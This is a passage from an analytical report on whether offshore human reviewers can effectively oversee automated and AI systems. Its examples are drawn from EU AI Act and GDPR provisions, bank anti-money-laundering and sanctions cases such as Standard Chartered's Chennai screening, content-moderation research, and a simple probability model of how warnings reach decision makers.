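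The Act doesn't define "necessary authority". A bank could buy a lending system with a stop button, give the button to a manager in Frankfurt, and let the reviewer in Manila reverse individual refusals. Article 26(2) doesn't clearly forbid this, and for some systems it may be sensible. Article 26(5) gives the reviewer's reports some weight, because a deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But that duty falls on the bank and gives the reviewer no power of her own.

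These obligations don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, a law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the obligations in the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Both articles are in those sections. According to DLA Piper, systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, or in their safety components, must comply from August 2, 2028.

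Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts when software alone can make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can't avoid this by having someone click "approve" on every decision. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that human oversight must be meaningful, and that the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer in Manila has that authority for her 50 cases, and the guidelines don't require that she also be able to pause the model.

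The EU's Court of Justice has also gone some way toward considering who holds authority in practice. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The process therefore still falls under Article 22 if a loan officer is free to ignore the score but almost never does.

None of these provisions on overseers mentions where the overseer works, so under them a person's authority to overrule an AI system does not depend on location. Other rules do restrict where some control staff may work or where personal data may be sent.

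### Lost through distance or withheld by design

An offshore reviewer may lack authority because she is far away, or because her employer gives it to nobody in her job. One way to tell is to ask whether she would gain authority by doing the same job at headquarters. An at-scale reviewer at Meta would still be unable to enforce the fake-persona rule. A senior HSBC validator would have the same delegated power to approve reports in London as she has in Bengaluru. In both cases, formal authority depends on the job rather than the location.

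Distance may still be partly to blame, because headquarters also writes the job descriptions. An executive who has never met a center's staff may give them narrower jobs than he would give people he knows. That would be an effect of distance, even though it looks like design. Meta's concern about inconsistency between regions is close to an example, but it is about reviewers being spread out rather than far from headquarters. One large office in Manila would cause less inconsistency than ten small ones in ten countries.

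Companies also have reasons unrelated to location for not letting reviewers stop a system. If 200 reviewers could each pause a product, and each did so by mistake once a year, the company would have about four needless pauses every working week. Aghion and Tirole would expect a firm to keep such a decision at headquarters, because it matters a great deal to the whole company and because a pause in one unit can hurt the others. They would expect more delegation where headquarters can trust its staff to share its goals. They mention recruitment, training and career design as ways to increase that trust, all of which a company can use abroad.

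The design of the job therefore explains formal authority better than distance does. The explanation for real authority is less clear. A reviewer who asks a stranger to pause a profitable model on inconclusive evidence is at a disadvantage that a colleague in the same office might not have, and a job description can't remove that disadvantage.

A company could reduce this disadvantage by changing what happens when nobody answers. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can reverse her afterwards at some cost. The reviewer in Manila might have the power to suspend automatic refusals of recent movers for 24 hours and send those applications to human staff. If the model's owner in Frankfurt were asleep or skeptical, the suspension would stand until he looked into it. The bank would have to handle some false alarms, but far fewer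 than if she could switch off the whole model. She would not have to convince him before acting, and he would need a reason to restart the refusals.

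## What remote reviewers can and cannot see

The reviewer in Manila could notice that her bank's model refused recent movers only because her screen showed how long each applicant had lived at their address. If the bank's privacy team had removed addresses and dates before sending the files abroad, she would have seen 50 refusals a day, some for no obvious reason. The software that picks her cases could also have hidden the pattern. If it had sent her only applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, and the model had scored recent movers far below it, she would never have seen a recent mover.

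A reviewer at headquarters with the same queue and redacted files would miss the same fault as a remote reviewer. Distance matters if the company or the law lets reviewers abroad see less than reviewers at home, or if reviewers abroad understand less of what they see.

### Alerts that nobody opens

Banks use software to scan payments and raise alerts about possible money laundering. Some then use more software to decide which alerts a human analyst needs to read. Community Federal Savings Bank, a small bank in Woodhaven, New York, did this while its payment processing business grew quickly from 2020. The OCC (2026) announced an order against the bank on May 21, 2026.

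In its *Consent Order*, the OCC found fault with both layers of the bank's software. The bank had not adjusted its alert thresholds to suit its riskier new business, so some suspicious payments probably raised no alert. Its triage tool had flaws in its logic, data and method, and closed alerts that should have gone to further review. According to the order, the tool "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The order gives no figure and doesn't mention where the bank's analysts worked. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

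Most alerts of this kind are false alarms, so a high closure rate can be appropriate. But an analyst can't tell from her own queue whether the tool is closing the right alerts, because the ones it closes never reach her. To check, someone has to review a sample of the closed alerts. Suppose a tool closes 9,500 of 10,000 alerts and 1% of the closed ones are suspicious. The bank would miss 95 cases, but a random sample of 300 closed alerts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Staff in Bengaluru could run this check as well as staff in New York if the bank let them see the closed alerts.

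Community Federal's internal auditor failed to test the high-risk parts of its anti-money-laundering program effectively. The bank must hire an outside consultant to look for unreported suspicious activity, including in transactions that the bank's software closed automatically, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

Banks don't always close such gaps when they find them. The OCC fined Bank of America $750 million in October 2026, partly because its system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity wasn't reaching its investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026).

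### Reports that staff abroad may not read

Some information is missing from an offshore analyst's screen because US law keeps it from her. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bureau's own order against Bank of America, sets out when this duty applies. The transactions must total at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect at least one of these things:

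- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money in order to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Act's reporting or record-keeping requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful or business purpose, or isn't the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

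The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts that may justify a report.

A bank may not share a suspicious activity report (SAR), or anything that would reveal that one exists, with people outside a small permitted group. FinCEN guidance confirms that other information about the customer can generally cross borders, according to ICBA's *FinCEN issues guidance on cross-border information sharing* (2025). Similarly, regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may discuss the underlying facts with a customer but may not disclose that it filed a SAR, according to *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs* (Sanneh, 2026).

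Earlier guidance let a bank share suspicious activity reports within its corporate group only with foreign head offices, controlling companies and domestic affiliates, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Proposes SAR Information Sharing Pilot Program*. The US arm of a British bank can therefore show a report to its head office in London, but a US bank generally can't show one to a center it owns in Bengaluru, even though ownership makes most other confidential information easier to share.

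In January 2022, FinCEN proposed a temporary pilot program that would let banks share reports with their foreign branches, subsidiaries and affiliates. More than four years later, the general bar on showing reports to staff outside the United States was still in place, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programs. It would require the officer in charge of a program to be in the United States, still allow staff abroad to do some of the work, and leave the bar on sharing reports unchanged. The reform was still a proposal in late October, when the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) covered it.

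For example, an analyst in Bengaluru might review alerts for a US bank whose software has flagged a $40,000 payment from a furniture importer in Ohio to a new supplier in Turkey. Four months earlier, an investigator in New York had found that another of the importer's suppliers was a shell company, and the bank had filed a report. The analyst may see the importer's earlier payments, and the bank could lawfully tell her about the shell company. But a cautious bank might withhold the investigator's whole file because it probably discusses whether to report. The payment would then look to her like an ordinary purchase from a furniture supplier, and she would close the alert. An analyst in New York with the same training would see the earlier report and look harder.

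The analyst in Bengaluru can't conclude that a customer has no report just because she doesn't see one. If the bank hid the report field only for customers who had a report, its absence would reveal that a report existed, so the bank has to hide the field for every customer.

An invented example shows how much knowing about earlier reports could matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts concern customers with an earlier report, and that 40 of those alerts deserve a new report, as do 18 of the other 900. An analyst who has time to investigate 100 alerts thoroughly, and who knows which customers have earlier reports, can choose those customers' alerts and find 40 of the 58 that deserve a new report. An analyst who doesn't know and picks at random will find about six. The real gap would be smaller because the payments themselves contain clues, and an experienced analyst wouldn't pick at random.

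The restriction also makes it harder for her to learn which of her suspicions were good, because nobody is allowed to tell her whether the bank reported a case she escalated. The bank could protect the importer's case by sending every alert about a previously reported customer to its US team, but staff in Bengaluru would then get less practice with the customers most likely to be laundering money.

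This barrier is the clearest effect of location in this section. Two analysts with the same employer, job and skills see different things because one of them works outside the United States. The barrier depends on the border rather than on distance, so it would affect an analyst in Toronto but not one in Honolulu.

Some useful knowledge is never entered into any computer system. In its proposal, FinCEN (2026) accepts that small community banks may rely on what their staff know directly about customers and local markets instead of complex models. A branch manager in Ohio may know that a local importer's warehouse has been empty since spring, but an analyst wouldn't know this, whether in New York or Bengaluru.

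### Supervisors in the right country

Requiring a supervisor to be in a particular country can protect secrets, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor understands the work. In July 2025, Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported an extreme case in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers weren't allowed to work on those systems directly, so they worked through US-based workers with security clearances, whom Microsoft called "digital escorts". An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and send the commands for an escort to paste into the government's system.

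The escorts saw every command but often couldn't judge what it would do. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that the escorts wouldn't know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Microsoft said its escorts had the appropriate clearances and training, and its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data. Days after the story appeared, the company said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

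ProPublica's story described a risk of sabotage rather than a known attack, and the escorts supervised human engineers rather than an AI system. Still, their position resembles that of anyone who has to approve an AI agent's commands without being able to read the code. The escorts were in the right location, had complete access, and could refuse to paste a command. But they lacked technical competence, and Microsoft's contractors seem to have paid for little of it. A skilled engineer in Bengaluru would have judged the commands better, though the government had security reasons for not letting her see them.

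### Language and local knowledge

A content moderator can read a post and still not understand what it means. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied how this happens in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. These languages each have millions of speakers but are "low-resource", meaning they lack the high-quality data needed to train good AI models. The 18-month study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, combined a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, interviews with 69 people, including moderators and company policy staff, and four roundtables with 39 language technology experts.

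Some barriers came from the tools. Moderators who handled Tamil content had to review posts machine-translated into English, and they weren't told the original language. A moderator who reads a strange English sentence can't tell whether the original was strange or the translation was bad, and she doesn't know to pass the post to a Tamil speaker. One company also machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish before review.

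Hiring created other barriers. Outsourcing firms in East Africa mostly hired people from the country where they had an office, to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans moderated most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf in a dialect she knew less well. This problem came from the office's distance from users, not from headquarters, and moving the work to California would have made it worse. Several people who shaped policy for these regions didn't speak the languages, and one US policy lead said the company considered tailoring enforcement to a language only in a crisis or under government pressure.

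The rules could also leave moderators unable to act on what they understood. Former Quechua moderators worked from policies that the company had translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the offensive words had no Spanish equivalent, so the posts broke no written rule. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment, a kind of attack that US-based policies didn't list.

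### One global rulebook or many local ones

Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same rules everywhere, while TikTok and some smaller platforms adapt certain rules to a country or region. TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzania. It allowed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from Tunisia and removed the same video if it came from a Gulf country.

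Local rules account more for what a post means in the place where people will see it, but they are harder to apply. TikTok's moderators often forgot which interpretation belonged to which region, and some couldn't remember when researchers interviewed them. Local rules can also suppress speech, because a platform that follows national norms may remove posts about women's rights or from gay users who want to change those norms.

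A global rulebook gives moderators only one set of rules to learn, and companies say it gives governments less room to demand exceptions. It also makes remote supervision easier, because policy staff at headquarters can spot a mistake in any country by comparing the decision with a rule they already know. If the rule depends on how Tunisians view short sleeves, a supervisor in California has to trust the moderator's judgment or ask someone else who knows Tunisia. A company that manages reviewers from far away therefore has a reason to prefer rules that don't require local knowledge, even when it has hired local people who have that knowledge.

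JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform for Kiswahili speakers, takes a third approach and assigns moderators to posts from their own country. Its moderators only have to follow the norms they know best, and Elswah and colleagues found that users were fairly satisfied. But the platform has only about three million users and relies mostly on people rather than software, so it is unclear whether a much larger company could do the same.

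The study gives good evidence of how these barriers arise, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they cause. About 58% of the Tamil speakers surveyed had had posts removed or restricted, compared with 22% of the Kiswahili speakers. Partner organizations distributed the survey, so the respondents aren't a random sample, and they couldn't establish whether a removal was wrong. The researchers also didn't compare these moderators with others who worked at headquarters.

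### Culture or unclear rules

People who see bad decisions from an offshore team may be too quick to blame the team's culture. Ahmad spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian moderation firms and US policy specialists. Her paper, *Don’t Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, concludes that claims of cultural bias were largely unsupported.

Complaints about Indian moderators sound plausible. Indian moderators at YouTube once allowed a prohibited video of schoolboys fighting because they took the boys for adults. Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, heard in her research about Indian moderators who kept removing permitted pictures of people in bikinis. Ahmad argues that people apply a double standard, blaming Indian culture for Indian moderators' mistakes but complicated rules or poor training for the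 mistakes of moderators in general. Facebook's reviewers disagree with one another about hate speech, and American moderators find the policies hard to follow too.

Ahmad is right that a list of mistakes by Indian moderators proves little without a similar list for Americans who reviewed similar posts. Her evidence that the training works is weaker. An executive described three weeks of training in the client's culture, and a moderator described guidelines of 80 to 90 pages. But the executive's firm sells moderation, and Ahmad reports no error rates. She also concedes that training was sometimes insufficient for sexual content. One moderator at a large video platform told her that the platform had removed its India team because of different norms about what counts as sexual.

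Her argument fits much of what Elswah and colleagues found. A moderator who doesn't know that a post was originally in Tamil will make mistakes whatever her culture, and the remedy is to show her the original. The Kenyan who reviews Tanzanian posts does lack some cultural knowledge, but the problem is how the vendor assigns work, not Kenyans' ability as moderators. A company that blames culture may replace the team and keep the translation tool that caused the errors.

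### What headquarters doesn't learn

Information also gets lost on its way from reviewers to decision makers. Suppose 40 moderators in Nairobi each see three posts in a week that use a new slang word to threaten an ethnic group. The word isn't on the company's list of slurs, so each moderator clicks "no violation". The company's records then list all 120 threats as acceptable posts.

Elswah and colleagues point out that moderators' decisions become training data for automated moderation. Software trained on these 120 decisions may treat the word as harmless and send fewer such posts to a human the next week. The company would then have even less reason to suspect a problem that 40 of its reviewers could have explained in a sentence.

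*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports similar complaints from people inside the industry. Lindsay Blackwell, a researcher who has worked at Meta and Twitter, ran six online workshops with 33 practitioners in June and July 2022. The practitioners had a median of six years' experience and included current and former employees of large platforms, academics and people from nonprofits. Each group listed obstacles to good moderation and chose the most important. Participants then worked in pairs to map how moderation works, redrew their maps as if they could change anything, and discussed what companies could achieve in one, five and ten years.

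A researcher from civil society told the workshops that moderators "notice all the trends" but don't feel they have a voice. A Google data scientist who had previously worked at Facebook said companies keep contractors "partitioned off somewhere else", where other employees have little idea what they do. Roberts, who took part after working as a researcher at Twitter, said engineers and a product manager typically build the tools with very little input from moderators.

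Asking moderators for their views doesn't necessarily solve this. Roberts said that when she visited outsourcing firms, she felt that employees couldn't speak freely, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. She added that moderators' work is so narrow that they may not understand what the toolmakers are asking. Their quotas also leave them little time to investigate an unfamiliar word or explain it to anyone.

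Staff at headquarters have weak incentives to learn what remote reviewers know. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that performance reviews at Facebook rewarded new features and large engineering projects, so people dropped hard but essential tasks such as working with the outsourcing sites. This is a more specific explanation than distance, because bringing knowledge back from a remote site is tedious work for which Facebook staff could expect little credit.

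Outside experts had a similar experience. The same civil society researcher helped compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms in Middle Eastern languages for Facebook, without pay, and never saw the company apply them. Even employees near the top struggled to be heard. Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, said that communication flowed from the top down and that engineering and policy staff found it very hard to convince chief executives of anything they had learned from below. Some of what looks like an offshore problem therefore affects anyone who isn't an executive.

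Blackwell's sample limits how much we can conclude from these accounts. She recruited people partly through her own professional relationships, because employees who speak about their companies risk their jobs. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated. Nine had moderated content themselves, some as volunteers, but she acknowledges that workers in more precarious jobs are largely missing and says future research should include workers in poorer countries. The claim that offshore moderators spot trends first and can't get anyone to listen comes mostly from their better-paid colleagues, and the workshops didn't test whether moderators spot trends before software or users do.

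Elswah and colleagues did interview moderators in several of those countries, and the moderators similarly said they had little power to change a policy, even when they were the company's main experts on a language. But the study found online forums where moderators told policy teams when a rule didn't work in Tamil and explained the rules to users in blog posts. The companies running those forums had also hired native Tamil speakers to help write the rules, so someone on the policy side could understand a moderator's report of an unfamiliar insult.

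## How a warning travels from reviewer to decision maker

A moderator's report of an unfamiliar insult doesn't help the people the insult targets until someone with power over the rules or the software acts on it. For a warning to work, a reviewer has to see the problem, recognize it as a problem, and report it, and a decision maker has to act on the report in time.

### Four steps multiplied together

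The chance that a company stops a problem is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(recognized, if seen) × P(reported, if recognized) × P(acted on in time, if reported)

Suppose the probabilities of success at the four steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. (I made up these figures and the others in the table below.) Of 1,000 problems, reviewers would see 900, recognize 720 and report 504. Decision makers would act in time on about 302, or 30% of the original problems, even though each step succeeds more often than it fails.

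| Situation | Seen | Recognized | Reported | Acted on in time | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Better recognition | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Better response | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Better response, which encourages reporting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 55% |
| Every chance a tenth lower | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 20% |

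If the company trained its reviewers to recognize 90% of the problems they see, it would stop 34% of all problems. If it got decision makers to act on 90% of reports instead, it would stop 45%. The second gain is larger mostly because the response has more room to improve. Raising the chance of a response by only 10 percentage points would bring the total to 35%, barely more than the same rise in recognition would. But even if reviewers saw, recognized and reported every problem, the weak response would limit the company to stopping 60% of them.

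The four chances also affect one another. Reviewers will probably send more reports if they see them lead to changes, and may stop sending them if they hear nothing back. The 55% in the table is based on the assumption that a better response raises the chance of a report from 0.7 to 0.85.

The bottom row is the most relevant to distance. If distance cut the chance of success at each step by a tenth, no single step would look much worse, but the company would stop about a third fewer problems. A manager who audited each step separately could easily conclude that distance hardly mattered.

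This is a simplified picture, since customers, auditors or journalists may raise a problem that reviewers missed. It also leaves out false alarms, which would cause needless pauses if a company acted on every report it received.

### Where distance could lower the chances

Software and law mostly determine what a reviewer can see. A US rule, for example, prevents staff abroad from seeing suspicious activity reports. Working abroad could make it easier or harder for a reviewer to recognize a problem. A Kenyan moderator will understand a threat in Kiswahili better than a moderator in California, but a validator in Bengaluru may know less than a New Yorker about how Americans repay their debts.

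Reporting is more vulnerable because a warning from a vendor's reviewer may pass through three other people before it reaches anyone who can act. If the reviewer and each of the three pass on nine warnings in ten, only about 66% get through, even though nobody is especially timid or careless. These extra layers come from the contract rather than from distance.

Having many reviewers helps less when they all report through the same channel. In the earlier example, 40 moderators in Nairobi saw threats that used a new slang word. If each independently had a 5% chance of reporting the word, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But they all use the same form and answer to the same few supervisors. If the form has no place to mention a new word, probably none of them will report it.

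Time zones make it harder to act on a warning quickly, especially when the decision maker has questions. Suppose an analyst in Bengaluru emails a warning to a manager in New York at 5 p.m. on a Monday in winter, when it is 6:30 a.m. in New York. The manager reads it at 9 a.m. and replies with a question, but the analyst has gone home. She answers first thing on Tuesday, and he reads her answer at 9 a.m. that day, 24 hours after he asked. A second question would take another day. Two people in the same office could settle both questions in one morning.

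### Suicide threats on live video

Some companies have a fast route for the most urgent warnings. Sana Ahmad's *Within and Without* (2019) quotes a contracted moderator in India who had worked on live video. When someone was in serious danger, for example from a suicide attempt, the moderator could escalate the video to an office in California, which would give the local authorities all the details within 24 hours.

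The moderator knew which cases to escalate and where to send them, and the California office knew what to do next, so much of the reporting step was covered. But 24 hours is far too long to wait if an attempt is already under way. If a user in Pune threatened suicide and a moderator in Hyderabad saw it, the warning would go to California before it reached the police in Pune. The moderator didn't say how often help arrived in time, but did describe people who just sat and talked before killing themselves, which would have given a moderator in California no more warning.

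Sana Ahmad did fieldwork in India from January to April 2019. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) draws on 35 interviews, including nine with moderators and six with managers at the Indian firms that supply moderation. *Moderating in Obscurity* (Ahmad and Krzywdzinski, 2022) covers the same work process at greater length.

Under their contracts with suppliers, social media companies write the policies and manage training, while the suppliers handle wages, leave and workplace conflicts. The contracts rely on easily measured things, such as the number of posts and the time taken.

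Moderators' powers vary by contract. Some can delete posts and ban users, while others can only tag a post with the policy it breaks, and a smaller team above them may make the final decision. Because a tag can only refer to an existing policy, moderators can't use it to escalate a danger that the policy writers didn't foresee.

A moderator who thinks her targets make her miss real threats has few people to tell. Ahmad found that the social media companies played no role in conflicts between moderators and suppliers. The supplier has agreed to the contract and may not want to tell its client that the targets are unworkable. The moderator has also signed a non-disclosure agreement, so she can't describe the work to a journalist or researcher without risking her job.

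The study interviewed only nine moderators, too few to establish how common these problems are, and no international social media company took part. It is therefore much more informative about why a warning might not leave India than about what happens to one that reaches California. It also doesn't compare these moderators with people doing the same job at headquarters.

### Sanctions checks in Chennai

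Standard Chartered, a London bank, clears dollar payments for foreign customers through a branch in New York, which has to screen them for people and countries under US sanctions. The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, criticized this screening in its *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* of August 6, 2012. In a 2011 examination, it had found that the branch had moved its entire sanctions compliance process to Chennai, in southern India, and that there was "no evidence of any oversight or communication" between the two offices.

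The bank had probably kept this work in-house, although the regulator called it "outsourcing". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the bank wholly owned Scope International, its back-office center in Chennai, which had more than 8,500 employees. If Scope did the screening, the two offices had no documented contact even though they belonged to the same company.

Without such contact, an analyst in Chennai who had doubts about a payment might not know whom to ask in New York, and staff in New York would have no routine way of learning that the Chennai analysts were missing things. But examiners rely heavily on records, so they could have missed informal phone calls. The department also didn't connect any particular illegal payment to the arrangement.

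The same examination found two other faults that would have caused trouble in any location. The screening system couldn't recognize misspellings or variations of names on the sanctions list, so some payments would never have reached an analyst. When a name did match, the branch had no record that anyone investigated before releasing the money.

The Chennai finding came near the end of a long list of accusations, most of them about deliberate concealment. The department accused senior managers of hiding about 60,000 transactions for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion, from US regulators. Staff at headquarters in London kept information from the New York branch by following a written procedure to remove or replace details in payment messages that would have identified an Iranian bank.

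In October 2006, the bank's chief executive for the Americas warned London that the Iranian business could cause "catastrophic reputational damage" and expose managers to criminal liability. A New York officer later recalled that a group executive director replied by asking what right Americans had to tell the rest of the world not to deal with Iranians.

Standard Chartered (2012) rejected the department's account on the day the order came out, in a statement that didn't mention Chennai. The bank said that well over 99.9% of its Iranian transactions had complied with the rules of the time, which allowed certain payments that began and ended outside the United States, and that the rest came to less than $14 million. It also said it had stopped taking new Iranian business more than five years earlier, so the 2006 warning may have had some effect.

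OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the bank supports part of this defense. OFAC concluded that the vast majority of the roughly 60,000 payments did not appear to have violated its Iran regulations. The concealment was still serious because regulators could not check which payments were legal without seeing who was involved.

The bank and the department settled within eight days, on terms set out in Lawsky (2012), *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered*. The bank agreed to pay $340 million and accept a monitor for at least two years. It also had to place permanent staff in New York to oversee and audit any money-laundering checks it carried out offshore. The announced terms did not require the bank to move those checks back onshore. In December, the Federal Reserve Board (2012) imposed a further $100 million penalty for failings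 that included insufficient oversight of the bank's compliance program.

The Chennai staff may have received more blame than the evidence supports. The Express Tribune reported that Lawsky had accused staff in India of lacking the training to judge whether Iranian transactions were valid. The matching passage in his order is about "overseas" staff who both altered payment messages and checked them for compliance. It cites an interview with a manager in London and doesn't mention India.

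Reuters' *As offshoring grow, banks grapple with oversight* quotes Bundeep Singh Rangar, who advised foreign companies on doing business in India. He said the biggest challenge in offshoring was management at the home end, where companies invested too little. He thought that with the right structure, it shouldn't matter whether staff were in Houston, Edinburgh or Chennai. Rangar had an interest in saying so, but his diagnosis fits the finding, since the New York office was responsible for overseeing work on its behalf.

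### Warnings that arrived and changed little

Standard Chartered told the New York State Department of Financial Services in 2011 and 2012 that it had greatly improved its sanctions controls. The improvements were not enough, according to the department's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019). Between November 2008 and July 2014, the bank processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million. This time there is good evidence of what happened to the warnings, many of which came from Dubai.

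In late 2009, an anti-money-laundering officer there realized that customers could fax payment instructions from Iran. Many faxes carried the sender's number, so the bank could look for Iran's country code, +98. The officer told nearly all the sanctions and compliance managers responsible for the region, including a senior sanctions officer in Britain, and drafted a rule requiring staff to regularly check a sample of faxes. Business staff in the United Arab Emirates complained about the extra work, and the sanctions officer in Britain removed the requirement. In spring 2010, others at the bank suggested flagging or blocking faxes from Iran. The bank blocked them in May 2014, and the change took less than a week.

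At Standard Chartered, warnings about one customer went no further than the sanctions officer in Britain. In April 2010, another bank rejected a large payment from the customer, a gas shipping company with an account in Dubai, and told Standard Chartered's New York branch that the company was Iranian. The branch immediately told the sanctions officer, who did nothing. The next day, a risk manager in Dubai found that the company's only owner was Iranian and that its account file listed an office in Tehran. The manager reported this to the anti-money-laundering officer, who passed it on to Britain. The sanctions officer let the payment through because an employee who managed customer accounts in the Emirates said the owner had denied any links with Iran. The bank didn't move to close the account until March 2012.

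That same month, compliance staff discovered that dozens of clients had used the bank's online platform from Iran. The technology team said it could block Iranian internet addresses "if the business agrees". The sanctions officers in Britain and the United States had the authority to have this done immediately. They tried to persuade business managers instead, and the bank didn't fully block access from Iran until July 2014.

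In these cases, staff recognized the problem and reported it to someone who could act, but that person didn't act. The officer in Britain ignored or rejected warnings from both Dubai and New York but believed an account manager in the Emirates, so he doesn't seem to have simply distrusted people far away. It seems to have mattered more that acting on the warnings would have lost the bank business or given its staff more work.

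A warning sent from the United States to Dubai could also fail. In May 2011, a senior compliance officer in the United States recommended a review of 19 companies with accounts at the Dubai branch. A financial crime officer for the Emirates dismissed the idea because the bank's policy allowed Iranian customers who lived there. The branch reviewed only five of the companies, and two of the other 14 turned out to be responsible for about $100 million in illegal transactions.

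The bank paid another $180 million in 2019. The department banned it from rehiring the sanctions officers in Britain and the United States and a senior executive who had also known of the risk. Regulators had the bank's emails because they were investigating a failure, so the record is poor evidence of how often warnings from Dubai succeeded, but it does show that a warning can reach the right person and still fail.

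### Why people hold back bad news

In other cases, the person who could give a warning never does. Researchers who study software projects call this the "mum effect". Ramingwong and Ramingwong (2013), in *A tale behind Mum Effect*, define it as a decision by someone involved in a project to withhold critical information. They argue that the problem is much more serious for software because most of the work is intangible. A visitor to a building site can see a missing roof, but an executive can't tell from a slide that a model failed half its tests.

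Ramingwong and Sajeev (2007), in *Offshore Outsourcing*, applied this idea to work sent abroad. According to a blog post, *information hiding* (2007), they built on research by Keil and Robey, who had identified fear of punishment as the main cause of silence, and combined it with G. Hofstede's five-factor model of cultural differences. They concluded that the mum effect was more likely in Asia than in the West, but wondered why they knew of no spectacular failures it had caused in offshore projects.

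That puzzle is a reason to be careful. One possible explanation is that people who hide bad news also hide the evidence of doing so, though a spectacular failure should be hard to conceal. Another is that national averages are a poor guide to how people behave in a particular office.

The same researchers later found some support for this second explanation. *Mum Effect as an Offshore Outsourcing Risk* (Sajeev and Ramingwong, 2010) surveyed students and IT professionals in Thailand, who shared a national culture, but only the professionals had worked in the industry. On average, the professionals gave lower scores for fear of consequences, gaps in communication and "power distance", which means inequality based on seniority and other marks of status. The researchers suggested that IT companies may be less prone to the mum effect than Thai culture in general. The study was small (the reported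 statistics imply 77 people), and the professionals were presumably older than the students, which could explain part of the difference.

Deference to superiors still seemed to matter. Among the professionals, power distance correlated strongly with team solidarity (0.7), and the researchers thought distance from supervisors might make colleagues more protective of each other. A tester might keep quiet about a failed check because a friend had run it, even if she had no fear for herself.

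A larger online survey of more than 400 Thai IT professionals found that culture was only weakly connected with the risks of offshore projects (Ramingwong, 2009, *Culturally Influenced Risks in Offshore Outsourcing of Software Projects*). Some cultural dimensions had statistically significant links to these risks, but the practical significance of the links was "not very high". With 400 people, a correlation of only 0.1 is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it accounts for just 1% of the variation in their answers.

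Both surveys measured perceptions. Neither compared Thai offices with Western ones or counted withheld warnings, so they can't rule out an effect of national culture. But they give a company little reason to assume that staff in Chennai or Manila will keep quiet, especially since staff in Dubai repeatedly warned Standard Chartered.

Employment terms offer a more direct explanation. Many of the moderators Ahmad interviewed were in their first job. Those who kept missing their targets received a formal warning, then had to move to simpler work, and finally lost their jobs. A worker in that position, in any country, has good reason not to draw attention to a mistake. The employer has similar worries, because most of its contracts cover a single project and the client can take the next one elsewhere. A capability center has no contract to lose, but its managers may fear that headquarters will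 move the work to another center.

People also stay silent when they expect nobody to listen. The post on *information hiding* notes that communication gaps occur when employees feel that others don't value their views or take them seriously. Distance could add to this by making it harder for a reviewer to find out what happened to her last report. Time zones give her another reason to hesitate. If at noon in Bengaluru she is only fairly sure that something is wrong, she has to decide whether to wake someone in New York at 1:30 in the morning.

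Sometimes a reviewer doesn't have time to raise a concern. In NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet*, researchers describe interviews with moderators in India who had to decide within seconds and be at least 95% accurate. One would never recommend "de-ranking" content (making it less prominent without removing it) because that would take time. This moderator worked on audio for an Indian platform, not for a company overseas.

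## Workload, targets and cost pressure

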